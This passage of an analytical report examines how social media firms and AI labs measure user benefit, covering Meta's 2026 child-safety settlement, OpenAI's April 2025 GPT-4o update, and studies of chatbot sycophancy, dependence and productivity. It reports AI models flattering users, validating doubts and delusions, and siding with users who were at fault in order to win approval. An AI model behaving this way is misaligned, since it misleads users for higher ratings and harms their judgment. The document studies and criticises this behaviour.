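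After the US election that November, Facebook temporarily gave more weight to its scores for the quality of news publishers, which put more mainstream news in people's feeds. Some employees asked whether the company could keep the "nicer news feed". Guy Rosen, who led its work on harmful content, said that Facebook had never planned to make such measures permanent. Ending the change was consistent if Facebook had designed it for an emergency, but it meant that the company never found out how people would respond over a year.

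### Whom the researchers answer to

Experiments and surveys correct a belief only if someone is free to report the results and has the power to make others act on them. According to Time magazine, members of Facebook's civic integrity team, which worked on elections and political misinformation, took an informal oath to put the public's interest ahead of the company's. But the oath gave them no formal power, and executives could reorganize the team whenever they liked.

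Facebook moved the team's staff into other groups in December 2020, a month after the election. Frances Haugen, who had been on the team, later said this was when she stopped trusting the company to invest what was needed to keep Facebook from being dangerous. Rosen replied that Facebook had not disbanded the team but had merged it into a larger one so that its methods could help with other subjects, such as health.

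A merger may well spread good methods, but it also scatters people who shared a doubt about the main metric. In Bénabou's model of groupthink, a person is more likely to ignore bad news when most of her colleagues do.

Academics had stronger rights in the experiments that Meta supported around the 2020 election. They had the final say over their papers, and Meta couldn't block a result simply for being unwelcome. Michael Wagner, a political scientist who observed the project, found the research trustworthy but described it as "independence by permission". Meta's staff handled the raw data and knew much better than the academics which questions the data could answer. Meta could also decline to join another such project.

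After Haugen's leak, Meta "dramatically curtailed" its internal research and data sharing, according to Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures*, which gives no figures. Meta later surveyed teenagers and clinicians, so the research didn't stop. Jason Sattizahn's account of lawyers removing questions suggests that Meta cut back partly by limiting what researchers could ask, which a count of studies wouldn't show.

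Researchers can also be free to find a problem but have no way to fix it. George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's "teen mental well-being team" from 2022 to 2023, testified in August 2026 that the team had limited freedom to launch features that helped. One feature prompted teenagers to take a 10-minute break after long scrolling, but they had to turn it on, and only 0.165% did. Platformer, citing Bloomberg's report of the testimony, writes that Volichenko's manager told him not to worry about such figures because the team existed partly to protect the company in coming lawsuits.

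This is one former employee's memory of a conversation, and he was a witness for the states. PBS News reported that Adam Mosseri, by then the head of Instagram, defended the company's record on child safety at the same trial. The adoption figure is harder to dismiss, because a company that wanted the feature to work could have turned it on by default.

### What the states got from Meta

The trial ended in its second week, when Meta settled. In the consent judgment, a court order whose terms both sides had accepted, Meta promised to limit teenagers to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and to block most features between midnight and 6 a.m. It will mute most notifications during school hours and hide like counts for teenagers by default, which it had declined to do after Project Daisy. The prompts to take a break will appear every 15 minutes unless someone turns them off. Meta denied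 the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, and it must make these changes whether or not anyone there has changed their mind.

News reports and official statements give different counts of the states and territories in the deal, mostly because Texas settled separately, for about $1 billion. Platformer counts 47 states, the District of Columbia and US territories. With three territories, that makes the 51 attorneys general in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Adding Texas would give the 52 in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) and the "four dozen states" in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026). The count of 27 in MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026) may cover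 only states that were already suing in the federal court.

The settlement is worth up to $17.1 billion, or about $18 billion with Texas. About $5.3 billion of this depends on what Meta's rivals do. Without that part, the total is nearly $12 billion, or about $12.7 billion with Texas, which is the figure Scientific American gives.

An independent auditor will check whether Meta keeps its promises. Meta and a bipartisan committee of up to six attorneys general's offices must agree on the auditor. According to Bansal and Hendrix's description of the text, the auditor can question Meta's staff and see the raw data, internal documents and messages needed to evaluate how Meta carries out the terms. The auditor can also take concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a "material weakness", Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding.

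The independent auditor is in a stronger position than Meta's own researchers were, because Meta can't dissolve the auditor's team or keep its findings from the states. Whistleblowers consider the auditor a key part of the deal, and New Mexico could not get one in the court order it won earlier that month, according to *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* (Swift, 2026). But the appointment has some of the weakness of ordinary company audits, because Meta can reject a candidate it expects to be difficult.

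Critics object most to the secrecy of the reports. Jeff Allen, a co-founder of the nonprofit Integrity Institute, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the reports confidential. Parents then couldn't judge how likely Instagram is to put their child in contact with a dangerous adult, and outside researchers couldn't check the auditor's methods.

Arturo Béjar, who had testified at the trial, wanted Meta to be responsible for results. He argued that someone independent must measure the harm young people experience, and that the level of harm "cannot be what Meta says it is". An auditor who checks implementation can confirm that the break prompt appears every 15 minutes, even if every teenager dismisses it at once. To check whether the prompt works, the auditor needs to decide what it should achieve, such as less time on the app, better sleep or fewer regrets.

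The states describe the auditor's job more broadly. The Alabama Attorney General announced that the auditor and the states would regularly assess the "efficacy" of the features as well as their implementation. But the provisions that Bansal and Hendrix quote concern how Meta carries out the terms. A feature could also be effective by one measure and useless by another, so unless the auditor or the states choose demanding measures, Meta could comply fully without making teenagers better off.

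The planned research foundation could help answer that question. Meta will share data from consenting users with the foundation so that researchers can study how social media affects wellbeing. Platformer welcomed the idea but questioned how much freedom the researchers would get.

It is right to require consent, but doing so can distort the results. Suppose 20% of teenagers have serious problems with the app and are half as likely as others to share their data. Only 11% of the teenagers in the data would then have such problems. If Meta allows it, researchers could still run sound experiments on those who consent by changing the feeds of a randomly chosen group. Such experiments would probably be more useful than a larger collection of records, because researchers can't use records alone to separate the app's effects from the reasons people use it.

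### Did corrections last only when they paid?

Most of the cases are consistent with companies keeping a correction only when it also raises long-run revenue. If companies do behave this way, their own research will protect users only where users' interests coincide with the company's.

| Change | Effect on use or revenue | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bing targets sessions per user | Meant to protect long-run revenue | Still in use years later |
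| Google halves mobile advertisements | Lower revenue at first, higher later | Launched |
| Facebook sends fewer notifications | Less use at first, more after a year | Staff promoted the finding |
| Facebook gives the angry emoji no weight | No loss of activity | Launched after a long dispute |
| Facebook demotes posts "bad for the world" | Fewer sessions | Weakened until sessions recovered |
| Instagram hides like counts by default | About 1% less revenue | Dropped, then required for teenagers in 2026 |

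The guardrails that limited TikTok's screen-time tools and Meta's action against scams support the same conclusion, since both set in advance how much the company would give up to protect users.

In late 2017, Facebook began showing fewer viral videos, and Zuckerberg told investors that such changes had reduced use by about 50 million hours a day. He predicted that the business would be stronger in the long run, but he accepted a large and certain loss for an uncertain gain. Facebook later moved back towards video when it faced competition from TikTok.

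Facebook's reduction of political posts lasted longer, from 2021 until January 2025, even though those posts drew a lot of engagement. Meta then called the approach blunt and began to bring political posts back. The four-year duration suggests that the reduction wasn't purely cosmetic. But politics had also brought Facebook constant trouble with governments and the press, so showing less of it may have helped the company in ways that session counts don't measure.

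YouTube's decision to turn autoplay off by default for teenagers is probably the best counterexample. Autoplay had raised watch time, so YouTube could expect to lose some by turning it off. The company announced the change in August 2021, a few weeks before Britain began enforcing a design code for services that children use. Regulation may not have been YouTube's only reason, but the prospect of it makes this case weak evidence that internal research can persuade a company to give up revenue without outside pressure.

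The 2026 judgment suggests that competition is a large part of the reason. Meta accepted the two-hour limit for five years. If YouTube and TikTok adopt equivalent rules, the limit will last ten years and tighten to one hour per app. A new rival could also disrupt the arrangement if it has at least 5 million teenage users who spend at least 30 minutes a day on it for four months in a row. In its statement on the deal, Meta (2026) argued that the protections "will only be truly effective" if its rivals adopt them too. This argument is convenient for Meta but also plausible, because teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram can open TikTok.

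The pattern may look stronger than it is because of how the cases became public. Companies like to publish experiments in which users and the business both gained, as Google and Facebook did. Whistleblowers and plaintiffs release the ones in which a company chose the business over its users. Neither group would be interested in cases where managers quietly kept a change that helped users but cost a little revenue, and there could be many such cases.

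Companies can also be slow to make changes that wouldn't hurt their business. A former Amazon engineer recalls that pop-up advertisements won their A/B tests and stayed up for months, until staff could show that the ads hurt both customers and long-run revenue. At Facebook, a long dispute over the angry emoji delayed a change that turned out not to reduce activity. Neither company knew at first that it could do better for its users without doing worse itself.

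The same may be true of the posts that users called bad for the world. Sessions fell in the early tests of the stronger version. Use also fell when Facebook first sent fewer notifications, but the team waited a year and use recovered. To find out whether sessions would have recovered too, Facebook would have had to leave the stronger version running for a small group of users.

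## Do AI labs' measures of helpfulness share the weakness?

A company that builds an AI assistant has to judge whether each new version helps people more than the last. Like a team tuning a feed, it can ask users or watch what they do, and either kind of evidence can favour a product that leaves people worse off. But the weakness is less serious when an assistant does work that someone can check.

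### Five ways to judge an answer

Labs collect preference data by showing people two answers to the same question and asking which is better. They count users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and run A/B tests to see whether people come back more often to a new version. Expert testers talk to the model and report how it behaves. Labs also run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as solving maths problems or writing code that must pass a test. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes using all of these to review updates to ChatGPT.

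| Measure | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Choices between two answers | Which answer people like more | Errors they can't spot, and anything that happens after the chat |
| Thumbs up or down | Obvious failures in everyday use | The views of people who don't rate answers |
| Return rate | Whether people find the product worth reopening | Whether they return out of need, habit or attachment |
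| Expert testers | Problems that nobody thought to measure | Rare problems |
| Benchmarks | Whether the sum is right or the code runs | Whether the task was worth doing |

Of these measures, benchmarks with known answers are the hardest to score well on just by pleasing users, because a wrong answer is marked wrong even if the user likes it. Most personal advice has no answer key, so labs depend much more on people's preferences to evaluate it.

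### How a mild preference becomes a habit

Developers first train a language model on a large body of text, then on examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scoring software can be a preference model, which predicts the answers people would choose.

Suppose people compare an honest answer with a flattering one, and 60% choose the flattering one. A common way to turn such choices into scores is

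chance that people prefer A to B = 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

which gives the flattering answer a lead of about 0.41. Developers usually also penalize the model for drifting too far from where it started. If the strength of that penalty is β, training that runs to its optimum gives

new odds of flattery = old odds × e^(lead/β)

If β is 0.1, a model that flattered users 20% of the time before training would do so 94% of the time afterwards. Six people in ten mildly preferred flattery, but almost everyone would get it, including the four in ten who preferred honesty.

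The six needn't be vain, because someone who asks about a business plan may not know whether a warning is justified, and a confident, encouraging answer may look better. Suppose 70 of every 100 users have a sound plan, and 80% of them approve when the model praises it. The other 30 have a bad plan, and 40% of them approve when the model warns them, compared with 70% when it praises them. Praising everyone instead of warning those 30 raises overall approval from 68% to 77%, but the only users who get a different answer are the ones who needed a warning.

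This is how training on approval can produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. But labs don't train on approval alone. OpenAI also rewards answers for being correct, safe and in line with its Model Spec, its guidelines for how its models should behave. The result depends on how much weight each reward gets, as it did with MSI.

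### The update of April 2025

By April 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in under a year. For each update, staff tested many small training changes separately, combined the promising ones and evaluated the resulting model. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

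OpenAI later concluded that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Suppose the main signal lowers a flattering answer's score by 0.4 relative to an honest one, while each of three changes raises it by 0.15. The honest answer still scores higher with one or two of the changes, but with all three the flattering answer leads by 0.05 and training begins to favour it. Staff could miss this by testing the changes one at a time, but testing the combined model for flattery would probably have caught it.

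OpenAI had no such test in its launch process. Its benchmarks generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Those impressions were OpenAI's only grounds for holding back the update, and it launched because of the positive signals from users. It has since said this was "the wrong call".

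The update reached all users by Friday 25 April. It made ChatGPT flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. On Sunday night, staff changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, which removed much of the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The version OpenAI launched, called HH internally, had stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. Staff on the Model Behavior team, which handled ChatGPT's tone, thought it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users too much.

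OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion stayed out of the formal test reports, but then OpenAI left the most relevant warning from its staff out of its public explanation.

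The rollback also fixed less than it seemed to. OpenAI restored a version from late March, known as GG. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of them. But OpenAI did not want to lose GG's improvements over earlier versions in maths, science and coding.

### Was it an ordinary mistake?

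Much of this looks like honest error. Users did like the model in the A/B test, and the testers' complaint was hard to weigh against numbers. OpenAI began reversing the launch within days and published an unusually detailed account of what had gone wrong. Facebook took nearly three years to stop counting angry reactions in a post's favour. But HH's flattery was also easy to see, and users were mocking it online within hours. One who asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" was told the idea had potential. OpenAI put GG, whose flattery was subtler, back into service.

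OpenAI also had reason to take the testers more seriously. Its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, its staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. In practice, testers' doubts could not stop a launch when the metrics were good unless someone measured the problem they had noticed, and nobody at OpenAI had built a test to do that. Even sincere people who decide launches this way will tend to release whatever users like most.

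Evidence of motivated reasoning would be stronger if OpenAI had treated a fall in use differently from an unwelcome report about behaviour, and one episode suggests that it did. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Some users found it cold. In October, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told all employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI had therefore raised a company-wide alarm over weak engagement after putting GG into service despite its known sycophancy. The comparison isn't clean, since OpenAI faced strong competition in October and would have lost real improvements by abandoning GG. Someone who gave a lot of weight to staying ahead could make both decisions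 without any bias about what helps users.

In its first post on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when using feedback. It later added tests for sycophancy to its launch process, planned to let some volunteers try new models early, and committed to blocking launches over a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. This last commitment is the most valuable of the changes because it addresses the decision that failed. Long-term satisfaction should be a better target than an instant rating, but a person can stay satisfied for months with a chatbot that has persuaded her of something false.

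Users' attachment to GPT-4o made the correction harder. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reported that even people without delusions had formed strong bonds with their chatbots. Users protested again when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, although only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people. Some of them may have lost something that was good for them. By going ahead, OpenAI showed that it was willing to disappoint devoted users, but it had little to lose because there were so few of them.

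### When people prefer the answer that serves them worse

The April update was a single case, and OpenAI published no measurements of its effects on users. Experiments provide better evidence that what users approve of can differ from what benefits them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 models from several companies and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged every poster to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

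The researchers then measured how such answers affect people, in three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with one of two chatbots, assigned at random. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers told one to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unacceptable.

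| Outcome in the live-chat experiment | Difference with the sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the answers | About 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% higher |

A lab that compared these two chatbots by users' ratings, or by whether users intended to return, would choose the one that made people less willing to repair a relationship. In another experiment, the researchers varied the tone separately and it made no clear difference to people's judgments, so friendly wording did not explain the effect. People trusted advice less when they were told it came from an AI than when they believed it came from a human, but it influenced them just as much.

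The experiment is weaker evidence of how much harm flattery does. It had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may come from the critical chatbot pushing people towards apologies they didn't owe. The researchers chose ambiguous conflicts, and nobody established who had been at fault. They also measured what people intended to do after one conversation and didn't check whether they later made peace. The experiment does establish that an answer can get higher ratings while moving people's judgment in a direction many of them might reject on reflection.

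### Ratings before and after regret

Anthropic has examined the same problem in 1.5 million real conversations with its model, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to classify the conversations without having people read them. They looked for three risks: that a user would come to believe something false, hand over a moral judgment to the model, or let it make a personal decision that didn't reflect the user's own values. In one pattern, Claude wrote romantic messages that users appeared to send unchanged. Severe risks were rare. The most common, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

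The researchers also classified a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The researchers then looked for signs of actual harm. Ratings were well below average where users had acted on a message or judgment that wasn't really their own, often because they regretted it. But ratings were still above average where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs.

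This suggests that a thumbs-down can reveal harm only once the user has noticed it. Some people who had sent messages drafted by Claude came back to say "it wasn't me", and their ratings could warn Anthropic. Someone who now believes in a conspiracy against her may be grateful to the model that confirmed it. A lab that waits for longer-term feedback would hear from more people with regrets, but would still not learn about users who continue to hold such beliefs.

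The study's limits make the link between risk and approval uncertain. Users chose whether to leave a rating, and each rating covered a whole conversation. The researchers couldn't see how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. People who ask for a decision may be pleased just to get one, and some may still want to defer to the model after thinking it over. Still, the finding is more credible because it was awkward for Anthropic.

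Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model would pass on the bias in user ratings. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get a model to take over a user's judgment and generated 32 answers to each. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers then picked the best from samples of increasing size. If it favoured answers that took over the user's judgment, as raw ratings seem to, it should have picked them more often from larger samples. Their frequency changed little. Training a preference model on honesty as well as helpfulness may therefore remove much of the preference for such answers without creating a preference against them.

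### Do the heaviest users benefit most?

Another problem with return rates is that the heaviest users contribute most to them. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied heavy use. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice. They also assigned people to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

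People averaged 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot, and the heaviest user averaged almost 28. Those who used it longer each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. The coefficient on daily time was small for loneliness (0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4) and larger for emotional dependence (0.10 on a scale from 1 to 5).

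These results don't show that heavy use caused the harm. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and the topic at random, but participants chose how long to talk, and those having a bad month may have talked more. MIT Media Lab describes the links as "not causal" in its summary. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made people in general more or less lonely.

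The comparison between voices is also hard to interpret. People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT the most, at 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text. At a given length of use, they were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. But the voice influenced how long people used ChatGPT, so adjusting for time partly undoes the random assignment. A trial that randomly limited some people's time, as Allcott and colleagues did with phone apps, would better show how time spent affects loneliness and dependence. For now, the evidence gives OpenAI reason to check on its most frequent users before it counts their visits as a sign of success.

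### Feeling faster at work

People can misjudge how much an AI assistant speeds them up even at work, where helpfulness should be easier to judge because an employee who asks for a program wants one that runs. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured how AI affected the speed of 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. It randomly allowed or barred AI on each of 246 of their real tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

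The finding of a slowdown is out of date. In an update that February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial with newer tools, in which ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect, and METR thinks the true gains are probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for three of them and saves 5% on the rest. If the developer holds back those three, the trial will show a saving of 5%, when the saving across all ten is 18.5%.

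The best current evidence is that AI now speeds up many developers, but that their own impressions are a poor guide to how much. Part of the confusion is about what "more productive" means. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. For example, a researcher may use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of two days, and correctly report a huge gain in speed. But if she would never have spent two days building it, it probably wasn't worth two days of work to her.

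Even the lower figures may be too high. METR examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could see the resulting work for two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. They may have learned to correct for the illusion, or may have overcorrected. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the survey can't show what technical workers in general believe.

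### More code, fewer extra releases

Counting output avoids relying on impressions, but the result depends on what is counted. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier and compared what happened next.

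| What the researchers counted | Output with AI tools, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The number of new apps also rose in most of the four app marketplaces the researchers studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any marketplace. A company would report a seventeenfold improvement if it judged its coding assistant by lines of code, but a 30% gain if it counted releases.

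Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, MIT Sloan's report on the study, quotes Demirer as blaming human bottlenecks. People still have to review code, test it and decide what is worth releasing. The researchers estimate that AI output and human effort substitute for each other poorly, with an elasticity of 0.25. For a single stage of production that gives both equal weight, this means

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

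If code rises to 2.8 times its old level while human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. With unlimited code, output would rise by only 26%.

The tools wrote the code developers asked for, but people needed more than code, so the gap isn't evidence that the tools failed at their task. The study isn't a randomized trial, and it doesn't cover software that companies build for internal use, where much of the benefit may lie. It also can't measure quality directly, so some of the extra work could have made existing programs more reliable.

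AI labs face the same question about their own staff. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that this implies more than a doubling of researchers' total output, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. Either way, the gain in research output is likely to be well below eightfold.

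### Who pays for the assistant

A lab is more likely to scrutinize a flattering number if nobody's income depends on it. OpenAI's attitude to usage numbers changed as ChatGPT grew. Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that tracking how often people used the product was controversial in early 2023, when some colleagues asked why it mattered. By April 2025, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure. OpenAI had also hired thousands of people, many from technology giants whose products compete for attention. Fidji Simo, appointed in 2025 to lead its consumer business, had run the Facebook app. Hires from Meta may bring its assumptions with them, but they also know from experience how a metric can go wrong, so their careers are weak evidence of what they believe.

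OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company treats return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. This inference is reasonable for someone with a task to finish, and Bing's engineers relied on the same logic when they adopted sessions per user. The inference is weaker for someone who opens ChatGPT late at night for company, because she may return out of habit or loneliness, like the impulsive user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

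Advertising adds to the incentive because each visit gives a company more chances to show ads. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. It promised that ads would not influence answers, that it would keep conversations private from advertisers, and that it would not optimize for time spent. The last promise does not stop it from pursuing more frequent visits.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked at OpenAI for two years, resigned that month and explained why in a New York Times essay. She did not object to advertising itself, and thought the first advertisements would probably follow the company's rules. But she expected the revenue to give OpenAI strong reasons to override those rules later. She compared the company's promises with ones Facebook had made in its early years. Her argument is a prediction about incentives, not evidence that OpenAI had broken its promises.

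Anthropic took the opposite course the same month and announced that Claude would carry no advertisements. It argued that advertising rewards a company for keeping people talking, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. It also argued that someone who mentions sleeping badly should not have to wonder whether the assistant is trying to sell them something. The argument is good, but it is also convenient for a company that earns most of its money from businesses and subscriptions and used the contrast to promote Claude. Users in Anthropic's own study still gave higher ratings to the risky conversations, so a company can face much the same temptation without selling advertisements.

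### Where assistants differ from feeds

Subscriptions give a lab some reason to prefer shorter conversations, because answering each message costs it money. If a subscriber pays $20 a month and her use costs the lab $4, it keeps $16. If she talks to the model all day and her use costs $15, it keeps $5. A social media company has no comparable reason to prefer shorter visits.

But subscribers also have to renew, and they decide partly on how the product makes them feel. If 90% of subscribers renew each month, the average one stays for 10 months. If a more flattering model raised the renewal rate to 93%, the average subscriber would stay for about 14 months, and the lab would collect over 40% more from her without showing any ads. This is a realistic worry because people in Cheng and colleagues' experiment said they were more likely to return to the sycophantic chatbot, although none of them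 were paying.

Business customers are a better safeguard. An employer who buys an assistant for her staff cares about the work they produce, and she can give it to some teams before others and compare the results. Few people could run such a test on their own use of Instagram. The safeguard fails if she only asks her staff how much faster they feel, since METR found that experienced developers could be wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

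The most important difference is that people can check the results of some tasks. A program that crashes will annoy its user however warmly the model presented it, so her rating is real evidence of whether it helped. With personal advice, the evidence may come months later or never, and the friend who didn't get an apology can't rate the advice. The same update can also improve one kind of help and damage the other. GG was better than earlier versions at maths, science and coding, but it was also too eager to agree with people, so a lab that averaged its scores across all these uses could have recorded a clear improvement.

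## How far can an AI lab's own account of its helpfulness be trusted?

Outsiders who want to know whether an AI lab's assistant is good for users mostly have to rely on what the lab publishes. Social media companies have been publishing such accounts for longer, and lawsuits have exposed some of the data behind them.

### What platforms told Europe and what they had measured

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, pay for an outside audit and publish the results. Chapman and Steinberg of the Knight-Georgetown Institute compared these assessments with internal documents from the American lawsuits in two reports, the first on Meta and TikTok and the second on Snap and YouTube. All four companies told the EU that they protected children with features such as parental controls and screen-time tools. None published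 the data needed to judge whether those features worked.

The companies had much of that data. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk I*, a summary of the first report, many of the tools were used by fewer than 2% of minors. Facebook's parental supervision covered 0.15% of minors in March 2025, and Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not turn on an optional break reminder. Chapman and Steinberg found that 0.33% of teenagers on Snap were enrolled in its main tool for parents. A company that lists such a feature as a protection isn't lying, because the feature exists, but readers of the assessment would probably assume that it protects many children.

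Outside audits did little to close the gap. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) noted that the audits, like the assessments, contained few specific metrics, and that each platform and auditor had largely taken its own approach. ECNL (2026), a European non-profit, complained that TikTok rated one of its remaining risks "Medium" without giving the basis, so reviewers could not check the rating.

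The comparison has limits too. The companies say they have not yet had a full chance to present their own evidence. The documents describe American users, while the assessments are about Europeans. The figures below 2% are for tools that people had to turn on.

A legal brief can quote a company's internal figures without the definitions needed to interpret them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *What US Lawsuits Reveal About Platform Design That DSA Reports Don't* reports that 10 million minors spent more than six hours a day on TikTok, and that this group was the top 1% of its users under 18. If both figures described the same population, TikTok would have a billion users under 18. The figures probably use different periods, places or definitions, but a reader can't tell which.

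### What AI labs publish about their users

Some AI labs have published the kind of numbers that the platforms left out. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI also reported that its updated model responded as the company wanted in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version.

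Few companies would volunteer the 1.2 million figure if they only wanted to look good. But OpenAI gave no figures for earlier months, as Steven Adler, who had led product safety work there, pointed out in The New York Times. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether the problem was growing. The 91% is the share of answers that matched OpenAI's guidance, which clinicians had helped write. It doesn't measure what happened to the people in real conversations.

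Labs also report tests for flattery and for handling distress in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The results Anthropic published in December 2025 varied widely by test. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm. In longer simulated conversations, it did so 86% of the time. When Anthropic had it take over real conversations that older models had begun, the figure was 70%. In a similar takeover test for flattery, it corrected course only 10% of the time. A lab could truthfully have published the 98.6% alone. Anthropic published the low scores as well, although it could also show that the model did better than its predecessor on most of the tests.

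Studies of ordinary use depend more on users noticing a problem. For a September 2025 paper on how people use ChatGPT, OpenAI used software to infer from a user's next message whether the previous exchange had gone well. By July 2025, exchanges rated good were more than four times as common as those rated bad. This method had no signal when a user left without replying, and it counted a false answer as a success if the user thanked ChatGPT for it.

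Anthropic's November 2025 estimate of time saved relied on Claude's own judgment. Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimated how long each task took with AI and how long it would have taken without it. The average saving was about 80%. If a task would take 90 minutes unaided and takes 18 with Claude, the saving is 80%. If the user then spends 45 minutes checking and fixing the result outside the chat, the saving falls to 30%, but Claude's estimate from the conversation would still be 80%. Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't see this extra time. OpenAI asked workers at its business customers, who typically reported saving 40 to 60 minutes a day. METR's experiments with developers give reason to be careful with such reports.

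In each case, the lab chose the measure.

| What the lab published | Who graded it | Could a bad result have appeared? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on users in crisis | Its own software, and clinicians it had recruited | Yes, but a worsening trend could not |
| Anthropic on self-harm and flattery | Mostly AI models | Yes, and some did |
| OpenAI on the quality of exchanges | Its own software | Only if users showed they were unhappy |
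| Anthropic on time saved | Claude | Hardly, since the extra work happens outside the chat |
| OpenAI on time saved at work | The workers | Only if workers noticed it |

### Evaluators inside the labs

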